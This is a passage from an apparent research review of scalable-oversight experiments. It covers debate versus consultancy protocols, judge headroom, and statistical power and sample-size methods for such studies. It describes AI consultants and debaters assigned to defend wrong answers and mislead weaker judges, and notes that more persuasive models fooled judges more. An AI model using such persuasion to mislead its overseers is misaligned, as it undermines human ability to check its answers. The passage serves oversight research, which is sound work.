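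| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% | 28 | −2 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more | 28 | 10 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 28 | 22 |

In the last three rows, judges scored 28 points higher with debate than with no help, but debate's lead over consultancy ranged from −2 to 22 points. The gain over no help measures how much judges learn from two informed people or models who disagree, while the lead over consultancy measures how much the opponent adds to a single adviser who may be lying. An experiment can have plenty of room for a gain over no help and still have very little room for a lead over consultancy.

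With GPT-4 debaters, for example, the estimated maximum was about 42 points above guessing but only 12.5 points above consultancy. Baselines near 50% show that judges need help, but a second debater may still have little left to add.

Khan and colleagues also report the share of the headroom that a protocol recovers:

share recovered = (protocol − no help) / (full text − no help)

On a larger set of 400 questions, debate recovered about 60% of the headroom. This percentage depends on which baseline the formula uses. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, debate recovered 80% of the headroom over guessing but 54% over consultancy.

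The results for AI judges support the explanation that GPT-4 failed earlier because it lacked skill. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because the consultants improved most at defending wrong answers. Training or selecting for persuasiveness therefore widens the gap in judge accuracy between debate and consultancy. This isn't a direct test of why the earlier debates failed, since Khan and colleagues also changed the model, the length of the debates and other details.

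Human judges in their study scored almost as high as earlier readers, who got 89% with the full text. Letting the human judges question the debaters didn't make them any more accurate, but this result is hard to interpret because at 88% they may have had little room to improve. A ceiling effect is probably not the whole explanation, because AI judges, who could still have improved by about 17 points, got slightly worse when a model questioned the debaters.

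### How often the consultant lies

The lead over consultancy also depends on the choice to make consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time. In the human consultancies, judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant was lying. To average 74%, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If those two rates stayed the same and the consultant was honest in a share *q* of cases, accuracy would be

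60% + 28*q* percentage points

This equals debate's 84% when *q* is about 0.86, so a consultant that told the truth nine times out of ten would have done slightly better than the debates. In practice the two rates would change, because judges who knew the consultant was usually honest would trust it more and miss more of its lies.

Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case for ordinary AI training, and a model that sounds convincing on every question might be as dangerous as their human consultants. But a supervisor deciding whether to hold a debate also needs to know how debate compares with asking a model that is usually right.

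*Confirmation bias* (2025) used that harder baseline, called open consultancy, in which people talk to a model that hasn't been told to defend a wrong answer. Across two studies, neither opposing arguments nor guidance on what to research improved results overall. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of beating a model that is already highly accurate. Such a model leaves little room for improvement, even if the people it advises know almost nothing about the subject.

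### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges have no prior opinion about a story they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of its 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each judge gave an answer, took part in three rounds with AI advisers, and answered again.

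Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The final scores differ by 10 points, about the same as in the human debates over hidden stories, but debate improved on the judges' own first answers by only 7 points. Nobody in this comparison had studied the scientific articles behind the claims, so it doesn't directly measure how well a well-informed person would score.

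Rahman and colleagues also counted how often judges changed their minds in each direction. For judges with mainstream views, their figures imply the following:

| Share of all sessions | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Changed from wrong to right | about 15.5% | about 15.5% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Right at the end | 71.1% | 55.9% |

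Both protocols corrected a little over 40% of judges' wrong answers, but debate led judges to abandon 13% of their right answers, compared with 36% for consultancy. That difference accounts for debate's whole lead among these judges.

For sceptical judges, debate's lead was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy in this group rose with both protocols.

An experiment with a baseline at chance couldn't have shown this kind of protection, because judges who know nothing have no knowledge to lose. That design removes a risk that would exist in real supervision. A 63% baseline leaves less room for improvement, but it lets researchers see whether a protocol leads people to abandon true beliefs.

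### GPQA and the sandwich that models outgrew

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the hidden-story debates, built GPQA, a test that relies on real differences in expertise instead of creating ignorance artificially by hiding a text. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes how it works. GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors identified later.

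After a correction for blind guessing, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts knew between 53% and 65%. A protocol that passed on the experts' knowledge could therefore raise the outsiders' scores considerably.

Most researchers use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. Both experts who checked each question got it right, while most of the outsiders got it wrong. Keeping only questions that people fail usually raises the share with wrong answer keys, but requiring two experts to agree with the key helps offset this.

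When GPQA came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on its Diamond subset. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3%, missing about seven of the 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page because it no longer tests new models on the benchmark.

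Artificial Analysis compares these scores with the experts' 65%, but that figure comes from all 448 questions. Diamond contains only questions that both experts answered correctly, so experts would probably score higher on it, making the model's lead smaller than it looks. Even so, little headroom remains, since no expert can score more than 3.7 points above 96.3%.

Whether GPQA is still useful depends on who answers the questions. If researchers split the questions among copies of GPT-6 Astra, one copy alone will score close to the maximum. Human outsiders without AI would probably still score around 34%, so a debate could teach them a lot. But they could score about 96% by asking the model and believing it, so a debate could add almost nothing to honest advice. Researchers would also have to stop them from finding an AI model during their web searches, which was much less of a concern in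 2023.

Epoch AI suggests that new reasoning tests give up at least one familiar feature: using only text, being quick to do, being easy to mark, or having human experts who outperform AI. Giving up the last feature removes the experts who form the top layer of a sandwiching experiment. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, with a program to check any solution. If neither a lone model nor a team solved such a problem, the failure could be a floor effect, because nobody would have shown that the problem was within reach.

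### Does a hidden story test reasoning?

Hidden-text tasks don't become obsolete in the same way. Improvements in AI models don't make a person better at guessing the plot of a story they haven't read. The main risk is that AI judges may have seen the text in training. Khan and colleagues' AI judges scored 48% without help, so memory doesn't seem to have affected their results.

The drawback is that the judge lacks only information, while future AI systems may also reason better than their supervisors or be more persuasive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning intact. It also reports that when nothing is hidden, debate doesn't significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge for the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recommends experiments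 in which debaters and judges differ in several abilities.

One of Khan and colleagues' tests supports this concern. They gave AI judges only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. The judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments made it easier to defend a wrong answer, much as they may have done in the 2022 experiments. Much of the benefit of these debates seems to have come from the debaters finding the right passages in a text that the judge couldn't search.

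But the amount of text revealed can't explain why debate beat consultancy. Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after debates, even though debaters showed them only 3.5% of the story on average and human consultants showed them 5.8%. Which passages the judge saw mattered more. In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent who has read the story can supply that evidence and has a reason to reveal what the other side leaves out, so debate's lead also comes partly from better access to the text.

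This is a realistic problem for supervisors. An AI system that has read a million lines of code can mislead someone who has read a few hundred, even if that person reasons just as well. Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the text from the judge resembles supervising a much more knowledgeable system more closely than setting a time limit does. The hidden-story experiments are therefore good evidence that debate can help when one side controls the information. They are much weaker evidence about whether it helps a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

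QuALITY is poorly suited to testing that second case, because giving judges the whole story would remove most of the headroom.

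## The sample size needed to detect a modest gain

Hiding the story from the judges gives a debate experiment plenty of headroom, but the experiment can still miss a real gain if it has too few questions. Many differences in studies so far were between 2 and 10 percentage points, and chance alone typically moves a score on 100 questions by 4 or 5 points.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a true difference of a stated size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference it would detect with that probability.

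### How power analysis reached language models

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) argued in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that language researchers had largely ignored statistical power. They examined GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tests, and estimated how much a new model would have to improve on the best existing one for a test to detect the gain reliably. On SST-2, a GLUE test with 1,821 questions, the best model already scored 97.2%. A new model needed to gain about 1.0 point, but papers that claimed progress reported an average gain of 0.57. Card and colleagues suggested expanding or retiring such tests.

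*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for planning an AI evaluation and advises that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions. Many have far fewer. The usual formulas assume that a score varies from sample to sample along a bell curve, and *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against relying on this assumption with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

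The problem is worst at a floor or a ceiling. If a worker gets all 20 questions right, the usual interval has no width, as if the worker were certain to be perfect. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%. Ought's relay teams solved four of 40 puzzles, which gives a usual interval of 1% to 19% and a Wilson interval of 4% to 23%.

### The two-arm formula

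Suppose *n* workers answer alone and another *n* follow the protocol, with true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂. Each measured score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If the answers are independent, the variances add up, so the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is

SE = √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*)

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when there is no true difference. To pass that line in 80% of studies, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. Setting the true difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

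*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers. Detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% takes about 1,090 answers per arm.

The next table keeps the improvement in the odds of a right answer fixed at one third and changes only the baseline.

| Baseline | With the protocol | Gain in points | Answers needed per arm |
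|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6% | 1.6 | 3,520 |
| 50% | 57.1% | 7.1 | 760 |
| 75% | 80.0% | 5.0 | 1,090 |
| 90% | 92.3% | 2.3 | 2,370 |
| 97% | 97.7% | 0.7 | 7,480 |

The experiment needs nearly seven times as many answers in the 97% row as in the 75% row. Scores near 100% vary less, so the variance falls to about a seventh between the two rows. But the gain also shrinks, and the formula divides by the square of the gain, which falls to about a forty-sixth.

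For small gains, the number of answers needed per arm, *n*, is roughly 15.7 divided by *p*(1 − *p*)*b*², where *p* is the baseline accuracy and *b* is the change in the logarithm of the odds. For a given *b*, *n* is lowest at a baseline of 50% and rises equally towards 0% and 100%, so a floor increases the required sample as much as a ceiling does. The sample size also rises towards the ceiling when improvement is measured by the share of errors fixed. A protocol that fixes half of all errors needs about 150 answers per arm from a baseline of 75%, 430 from 90% and 1,530 from 97%.

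Guessing increases the required sample size. In the first section's example, a perfect protocol raises the score from 70% to 80% without guessing, or from 85% to 90% with guessing on two-option questions. Detecting that improvement takes 290 answers per arm without guessing and 680 with it.

### What the earlier experiments could detect

The formula can also be rearranged to give a study's minimum detectable effect, which is 2.8 times its standard error. The table applies both versions to several comparisons from earlier sections, treating all answers as independent. The exam study counts as 100 answers per arm because its participants shared 100 questions in each condition.

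| Comparison | Scores | Answers per arm | Smallest detectable difference | Needed per arm for the measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's film arguments, depth 1 and depth 2 | 65% and 69% | 51 and 49 | 26 points | 1,580 |
| Snippets without and with arguments, April 2022 | 73% and 71% | about 4,400 | 2.7 points | 7,900 |
| Exam questions, alone and with a chat model | 57% and 75% | 100 | 18 points | 100 |
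| Human consultancy and human debate | 74% and 84% | 96 and 154 | 15 points | 256 |
| GPT-4 consultancy and GPT-4 debate | 80% and 78% | 76 and 87 | 18 points | 6,500 |
| Recursive model calls, one and three levels | 56% and 58% | 50 | 28 points | 9,600 |

Of the experiments with people, Ought's comparison between depths was the least able to answer its research question. Its standard error was about 9 points, twice the measured difference. In the second debate experiment of 2022, the difference was even smaller. Under that experiment's simple incentive, accuracy was 74.8% without arguments and 72.8% with them, and detecting a true difference of that size takes about 7,600 judgments per arm. Each of the 13 judges in its main analysis would have had to make nearly 600 judgments in each condition.

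Relay would have needed about 14,700 puzzles per arm to detect an increase from 10% to 11% of puzzles solved, a relative improvement of 10% that would be enough for amplification.

The last column of the table is for planning the next study. Using the measured differences to calculate the power of past studies would be a mistake because, as Card and colleagues point out, the result only restates the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference). Kotawala (2026) makes the same distinction in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* and divides the number of questions in a test by the number needed to detect the measured gap. A ratio below one means that the test is too small to reliably detect a gap of that size, not that the two systems are equally good.

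### Weak studies exaggerate

Michael and colleagues found that human debate had a significant advantage over consultancy, with a p-value of 0.04. But if debate's true lead in judge accuracy is 10 points, a study with 154 debates and 96 consultancies would detect it only about 46% of the time. Based on the reported error counts, judges were right in 130 of the debates and 71 of the consultancies. If they had been wrong in one more debate, the p-value would have been 0.06.

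When a small study finds a significant effect, it tends to overstate the effect's size. With these sample sizes, debate had to lead by about 10 points to count as significantly better. If its true lead were 5 points, every significant result in its favour would have been at least double the true lead. Card and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a new model is truly 2 points better than an old one on a 500-question test and the two models agree on 90% of the questions. The study has a 25% chance of detecting the difference, and when it does, it exaggerates the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average.

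The 95% interval for debate's lead runs from about 0 to 21 points. Khan and colleagues later also found a 10-point lead with human judges, and that agreement is better evidence than the p-value of 0.04.

The claim that GPT-4 debaters gave no advantage is much weaker. Debate was 2 points behind consultancy, but the 95% interval runs from 15 points behind to 11 points ahead, which includes the lead found with human debaters. The leads in the two experiments differ by about 12 points, which is only 1.5 standard errors. There are good reasons to think GPT-4 debated badly, such as its repeated quotations, but the accuracy scores alone don't show that debate works better with people than with GPT-4.

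### Asking both arms the same questions

The two-arm formula assumes that the arms answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, researchers can use McNemar's test, which ignores the questions on which the arms agree and counts only those the protocol gained (correct only with the protocol) or lost (correct only without it). If the protocol makes no difference, each of these questions is equally likely to be a gain or a loss.

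| Questions gained | Questions lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.04 |

On the 200-question test from the first section, with a baseline of 70%, a protocol that corrects ten wrong answers and introduces no new errors raises the score to 75%. A test that treats the arms as if they had answered different questions gives a p-value of 0.26, while McNemar's test, which pairs the answers by question, gives 0.002. But if the protocol also gets five questions wrong that the baseline got right, McNemar's p-value rises to 0.30, and the researchers can't tell the gain from luck.

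The test also limits which gains can be detected near a ceiling. Even if every change is in the same direction, at least six questions have to change for a result to be significant at the 5% level. GPT-6 Astra misses about seven of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, so a team of its copies would have to correct six or seven of those without missing any that a single copy gets right. If the team corrected seven but missed one that the single copy got right, the p-value would be 0.07.

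For planning, let *d* be the share of questions on which the arms differ and δ the true difference in accuracy. The number of questions needed is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² (*d* − δ²)/δ²

Suppose a protocol correctly answers 5% of the questions that the baseline gets wrong and the baseline correctly answers 2.5% that the protocol gets wrong, with both percentages taken over all questions. Detecting this net gain of 2.5 percentage points takes about 930 questions if both arms answer the same ones, compared with 5,100 per arm if they answer different ones. With 200 shared questions, the power is about 25%.

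Pairing usually helps less than this. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 gaps were too small for the test to detect. Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut, in which researchers may take the sample size that several popular calculators give for an unpaired comparison and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the arms. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

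Miller's advice to use 1,000 questions also rests on a paired example. The example looks for a 3-point difference between two models whose question scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. Miller miscalculates the variance of the differences as 1/9 instead of 1/12, so the answer should be about 730 questions rather than 969. More importantly, the example assumes that each question's score contains no randomness, as when researchers read off the probability a model gives to the right option. In most decomposition experiments, each worker gives one answer that is right or wrong, and the same formula gives about 3,600 questions.

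Asking AI workers each question several times and averaging the results removes some of this randomness. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to 7. Further repetition helps little, because it doesn't reduce the randomness in which questions were chosen.

Even a small paired test can be useful if the arms rarely differ. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided McNemar's test to find small losses of accuracy in models modified to run more efficiently. The top five systems on *PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language benchmark, disagree on only 3.6% of its 322 test items. Yet at a stricter significance level of 1%, the test can detect only differences of at least 3.6 points, and the largest gap among the five is 2.8 points.

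Human judges are harder to pair than models because someone who has judged a debate about a story can't then judge the same question alone as if it were new. Researchers can give the same question to different people in each arm, which cancels differences in question difficulty but not in judges' ability.

### Answers that aren't independent

Ten questions about one confusing story are likely to go wrong together, so they carry less information than ten questions about different stories. If each cluster has *m* answers and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

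1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose an experiment needs 256 independent answers per arm, as in the comparison between 74% and 84%. If there are five questions per story, and answers about the same story have a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 360 answers per arm. If each judge also gives 20 answers in each arm, and those answers have a correlation of 0.05, it needs about 600. These correlations are invented, but they aren't large.

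Related scores increase the standard error much more on some tests than on others. Miller found that accounting for shared passages made the standard error three times larger on one reading-comprehension test but only 10% larger on another. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect AI models' judgments, 8,387 scores came from only 63 items and carried about as much information as 870 independent scores.

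Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the planning formula on school mathematics problems made from templates. The score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points from one sample to another when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates gave as much information as roughly 13 independent ones. Applying the design effect without adjustment underestimated the increase in variation by 13% to 21%, mainly because the experiment with many templates had used a large part of the available pool. Correcting for this made the prediction almost exact.

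This problem is hard to fix after the experiment. The usual method resamples whole clusters to see how much the score changes, but with very few clusters there is little to resample. When Qiu took 40 programming tasks from a single software project, 95% intervals made this way never contained the true score. Intervals widened using a correlation estimated from earlier results contained it about 95% of the time. A team planning a debate experiment would therefore do better to choose 100 stories with two questions each than ten stories with 20 each, even if the debaters have to read far more.

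Michael and colleagues' p-value of 0.04 assumes independent judgments. They acknowledge that the judgments weren't strictly independent, since they used several questions from the same stories, held multiple debates on some questions and had a different mix of participants in each condition. They ran robustness checks with partial controls. But a design effect of only 1.07 would have raised the p-value above 0.05, and their judges clearly differed in ability. Each judge in the better half got at least 90% of the human debates right, while the average was 84%.

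Clustering increases the required sample size less when both arms share the same clusters. If a story's difficulty or a judge's skill is the same in both arms, its effect cancels out in the difference between them. The remaining variation between clusters is in how much the protocol helps, for example if debate works on stories with a clear plot but not on vague ones. Miller gives a version of the clustered formula that uses the differences between arms directly, which suits most of the experiments here.

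### When a null result is evidence of no effect

A non-significant difference may mean that the protocol does nothing or that the study was too small. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories drift between AI models, reports a difference of 0.009 on 172 items in one comparison, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. The paper concludes that there may be no effect or one too small for the study to detect, and estimates that detecting a difference of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many items.

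An equivalence test gives a more useful answer. Before the experiment, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then calculate a 90% interval for the difference and conclude that the arms are practically equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. A small study has a wide interval, so it fails this test instead of appearing to show no effect.

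The April 2022 debate experiment does fairly well by this standard. Suppose each judge made 23 of the 4,400 judgments in a condition, with a correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same judge. The design effect is then 2.1. If adding arguments to the snippets lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, the 90% interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to almost no change, which is good evidence that the arguments didn't raise accuracy by as much as 2 points. For the GPT-4 debates, the 90% interval runs from 13 points behind consultancy to 9 points ahead, which rules out very little.

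Showing that two arms are equivalent takes a lot of data. If both truly score 74%, an experiment needs about 1,320 answers per arm for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 5 points of each other, and about 8,200 for a margin of 2 points. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tested whether emotional stories sway AI models' decisions, used a margin of 3 points and found an effect of 0.3 points across 14,618 decisions. With 20 decisions per condition, the study could have detected only effects of about 44 points or more.

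The equivalence margin should depend on what the protocol is for. Amplification may need only a 10% relative improvement over a single worker, which is 7.4 points from a baseline of 74% but 1 point from a baseline of 10%. A margin of 5 points would be reasonable at the higher baseline. At a low baseline, a relay could double the solution rate from 4% to 8% and still count as equivalent. An equivalence test on a task that hardly anyone can do is easy to pass but uninformative, so researchers still need evidence that performance on the questions can improve.

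### Scoring that spreads the results out

Besides adding questions, researchers can increase power by scoring answers in a way that separates workers who would otherwise tie.

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six AI models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so all six would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test. Human graders also assessed how much of the standard each model met, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 65%. The two models were roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

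Graded scores show progress that a floor would hide, and they usually vary less than pass-or-fail scores with the same average. Suppose the average is 65% and individual scores typically differ from it by 20 points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes about 250 answers per arm, compared with about 1,370 if every answer scores either zero or 100%.

Graded scores don't remove the need for enough tasks. Epoch's previous round, in October, had only 11 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A 17-point gap on 11 tasks would be just large enough to be significant if it varied by 25 points from one task to another. Graded scores also don't separate every pair of models. In the October round, the two leading models tied at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

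Partial credit would have made Relay more informative, since some of its unsolved puzzles had nearly correct answers or mostly working programs. But it would also have changed what the experiment measured, because a protocol might produce promising fragments without ever finishing a task. For some purposes, a nearly correct answer is useless. Researchers should decide in advance what deserves credit, and graders shouldn't know which arm produced the work.

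At the other end of the scale, researchers can require workers to be right repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four similar questions that are easy for people. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter score, the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

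If every try were independent, the strict score would fall much further, to 72% for a model that is right 98% of the time and 52% for one that is right 96% of the time. In practice, a model's mistakes concentrate on particular questions, so most families contain no mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that about half the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every try, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

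The stricter score also widens the gaps between models, but its error bars grow as well:

| Models compared | Gap on a single try | Gap when all 16 must be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.6 points (4.3 standard errors) | 29.4 points (6.6 standard errors) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.5 points (0.5 standard errors) | 5.5 points (1.6 standard errors) |

The first gap becomes more than four times as large, but only about 1.5 times as large relative to its standard error. That improvement is equivalent to having a little over twice as many questions. The gap between the top two models grows from half a point to 5.5 points but is still too small to be significant. These figures treat the models' scores as independent, and a paired analysis might separate the models better.

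Requiring consistency is useful only near a ceiling. A worker who is right half the time on every question would almost never get 16 answers right in a row, so the requirement would push moderately good workers to the floor. The requirement also magnifies mistakes in the answer key. If 1% of the questions have a wrong key, about 4% of the four-question families become impossible to pass. Unlike AI models, people can't answer the same question many times without remembering their earlier tries, so experiments with human judges have to get extra statistical power from more questions and more people.

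## 2024 to 2025: Language models as judges and workers on tasks of graded difficulty

When language models replace people as judges and workers, researchers can run thousands of trials cheaply, and can easily give both arms the same questions. They can also move a test away from a ceiling or floor by changing the difficulty of the task or the strength of the model.

### Nine tasks and four judges

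In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) took 128 two-option questions from each of nine tasks and made about 5 million calls to language models. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small Google model), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The tasks were of three types:

- Extractive: the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. One of these three tasks used GPQA questions, with an expert's explanation of the answer as the hidden text.
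- Closed: the judge and the debaters saw the same question and nothing else. These five tasks covered exam subjects, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and GPQA.
- Multimodal: everyone saw the same college-level question with its images. There was one task of this type.

Debate generally led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues consider a weak baseline. A judge answering directly, without hearing from a debater or consultant, is a stronger baseline.

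| Judge | Debate compared with direct answers, text hidden | Debate compared with direct answers, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When the text was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all four did better still when they could read the text. On the closed tasks, only GPT-3.5 gained from debate. That gain is uncertain, because if the four comparisons were independent and debate made no difference, at least one p-value would be this low 14% of the time.

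Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and the difference on those questions wasn't significant (p = 0.11). If debate and direct answering differ on a fifth of the questions, a test with 128 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. A test with the 640 closed questions can detect differences of about 5 points.

### Could the judges already answer?

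Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer to 84% of the closed questions when it answered directly, so its accuracy as a judge could rise by only about 16 points. The debaters were two copies of the same model and would probably get most of the remaining questions wrong too, so they had little information that could help the judge improve. One of them also had to argue against every right answer the judge would have given, so it isn't surprising that debate made this judge less accurate.

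A milder version of this problem may have affected the two middle judges. A judge that scores 75% alone, for example, has only about nine points to gain from advisers who are right 84% of the time. If debate closed half of that gap, the judge would gain 4.5 points, slightly too few to detect reliably on the closed tasks.

Debate didn't help Gemma 7B even when the text was hidden and the model had plenty to learn, so its failure needs another explanation. Kenton and colleagues think the model was too weak to learn much from a debate, which would be a floor effect caused by the judge.

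They also read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge made a logical error, often even though the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. Six of the 12 errors about common misconceptions involved ambiguous questions, so part of the apparent headroom on that task wasn't real.

Debate may also be at a disadvantage because of how the judges were trained. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges had much more training in answering questions than in judging debates, and they suggest training judges for the task.

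A smaller replication from 2024, *inference only debate experiments using math problems*, used 100 school mathematics questions, four judges and seven debaters. Debate didn't consistently beat direct answers, and more persuasive debaters didn't make judges more accurate. But the study could have missed a difference of 10 points. Also, one of its judges, GPT-4o, could probably solve nearly all such problems without help.

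*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides a better test. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge that can see the whole task decides whether the solution is right. The table combines this paper's scores with the solo solve rates from Elasky and colleagues' earlier paper. The last two columns show the judges' scores, which give equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

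| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Judge sees only the solution | Judge sees the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 71.9 | 90.6 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 66.1 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 78.9 | 79.1 |
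| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 72.9 | 73.9 |

Qwen3.5-35B solved more tasks alone than any other judge and gained 17 points from debate, while two judges that solved fewer gained almost nothing. If debate failed mainly because judges could already solve the tasks, Qwen3.5-35B should have gained the least.

The gains depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two rows, it was about equally good. In the other three, the judges ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score. A judge's practical ceiling in these experiments was therefore the critic's accuracy at checking solutions, which can be far below 100%. For example, gpt-oss-20B had 21 points left to gain, but its critic could not help it gain any of them.

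The judges that didn't gain also checked solutions themselves less often once a critic had spoken. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that included such a check fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate. Both differences separate the same two pairings from the other three, so it's unclear which matters more. One commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like a grader's assistant than an opponent, so the result may not carry over to debates in which each side must defend its assigned answer.

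### Two plateaus and the slope between them

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a curve for how a model's skill at an oversight game depends on its general ability, *g*. Skill stays flat while the model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line, and becomes flat again once more ability no longer helps:

- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ if *g* ≤ *g*₁
- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) if *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂
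- *E*(*g*) = *E*₂ if *g* ≥ *g*₂

The slope α is (*E*₂ − *E*₁)/(*g*₂ − *g*₁). Both skill and ability are Elo ratings, a system from chess that infers a player's strength from wins and losses. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In the debate game, the judge wins by choosing the right answer, and the chance of this is

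*P* = 1/(1 + 10^((*E*_debater − *E*_judge)/400))

Because real data may cover only part of the curve, Engels and colleagues fitted four versions: a straight line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau, and the full curve. They kept the version with the lowest value of 2(*k* − ln *L*), where *k* is the number of fitted parameters and *L* is the likelihood of the data. Each plateau adds one parameter, so it lowers this value only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1.

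The debate game used models rated from 1,103 to 1,377. On questions about common misconceptions, the judges' skill rose with general ability, while the debaters' skill stayed constant. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' result because debate is adversarial, and better debaters presumably strengthen the right case as well as the wrong one. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the debaters had reached a plateau.

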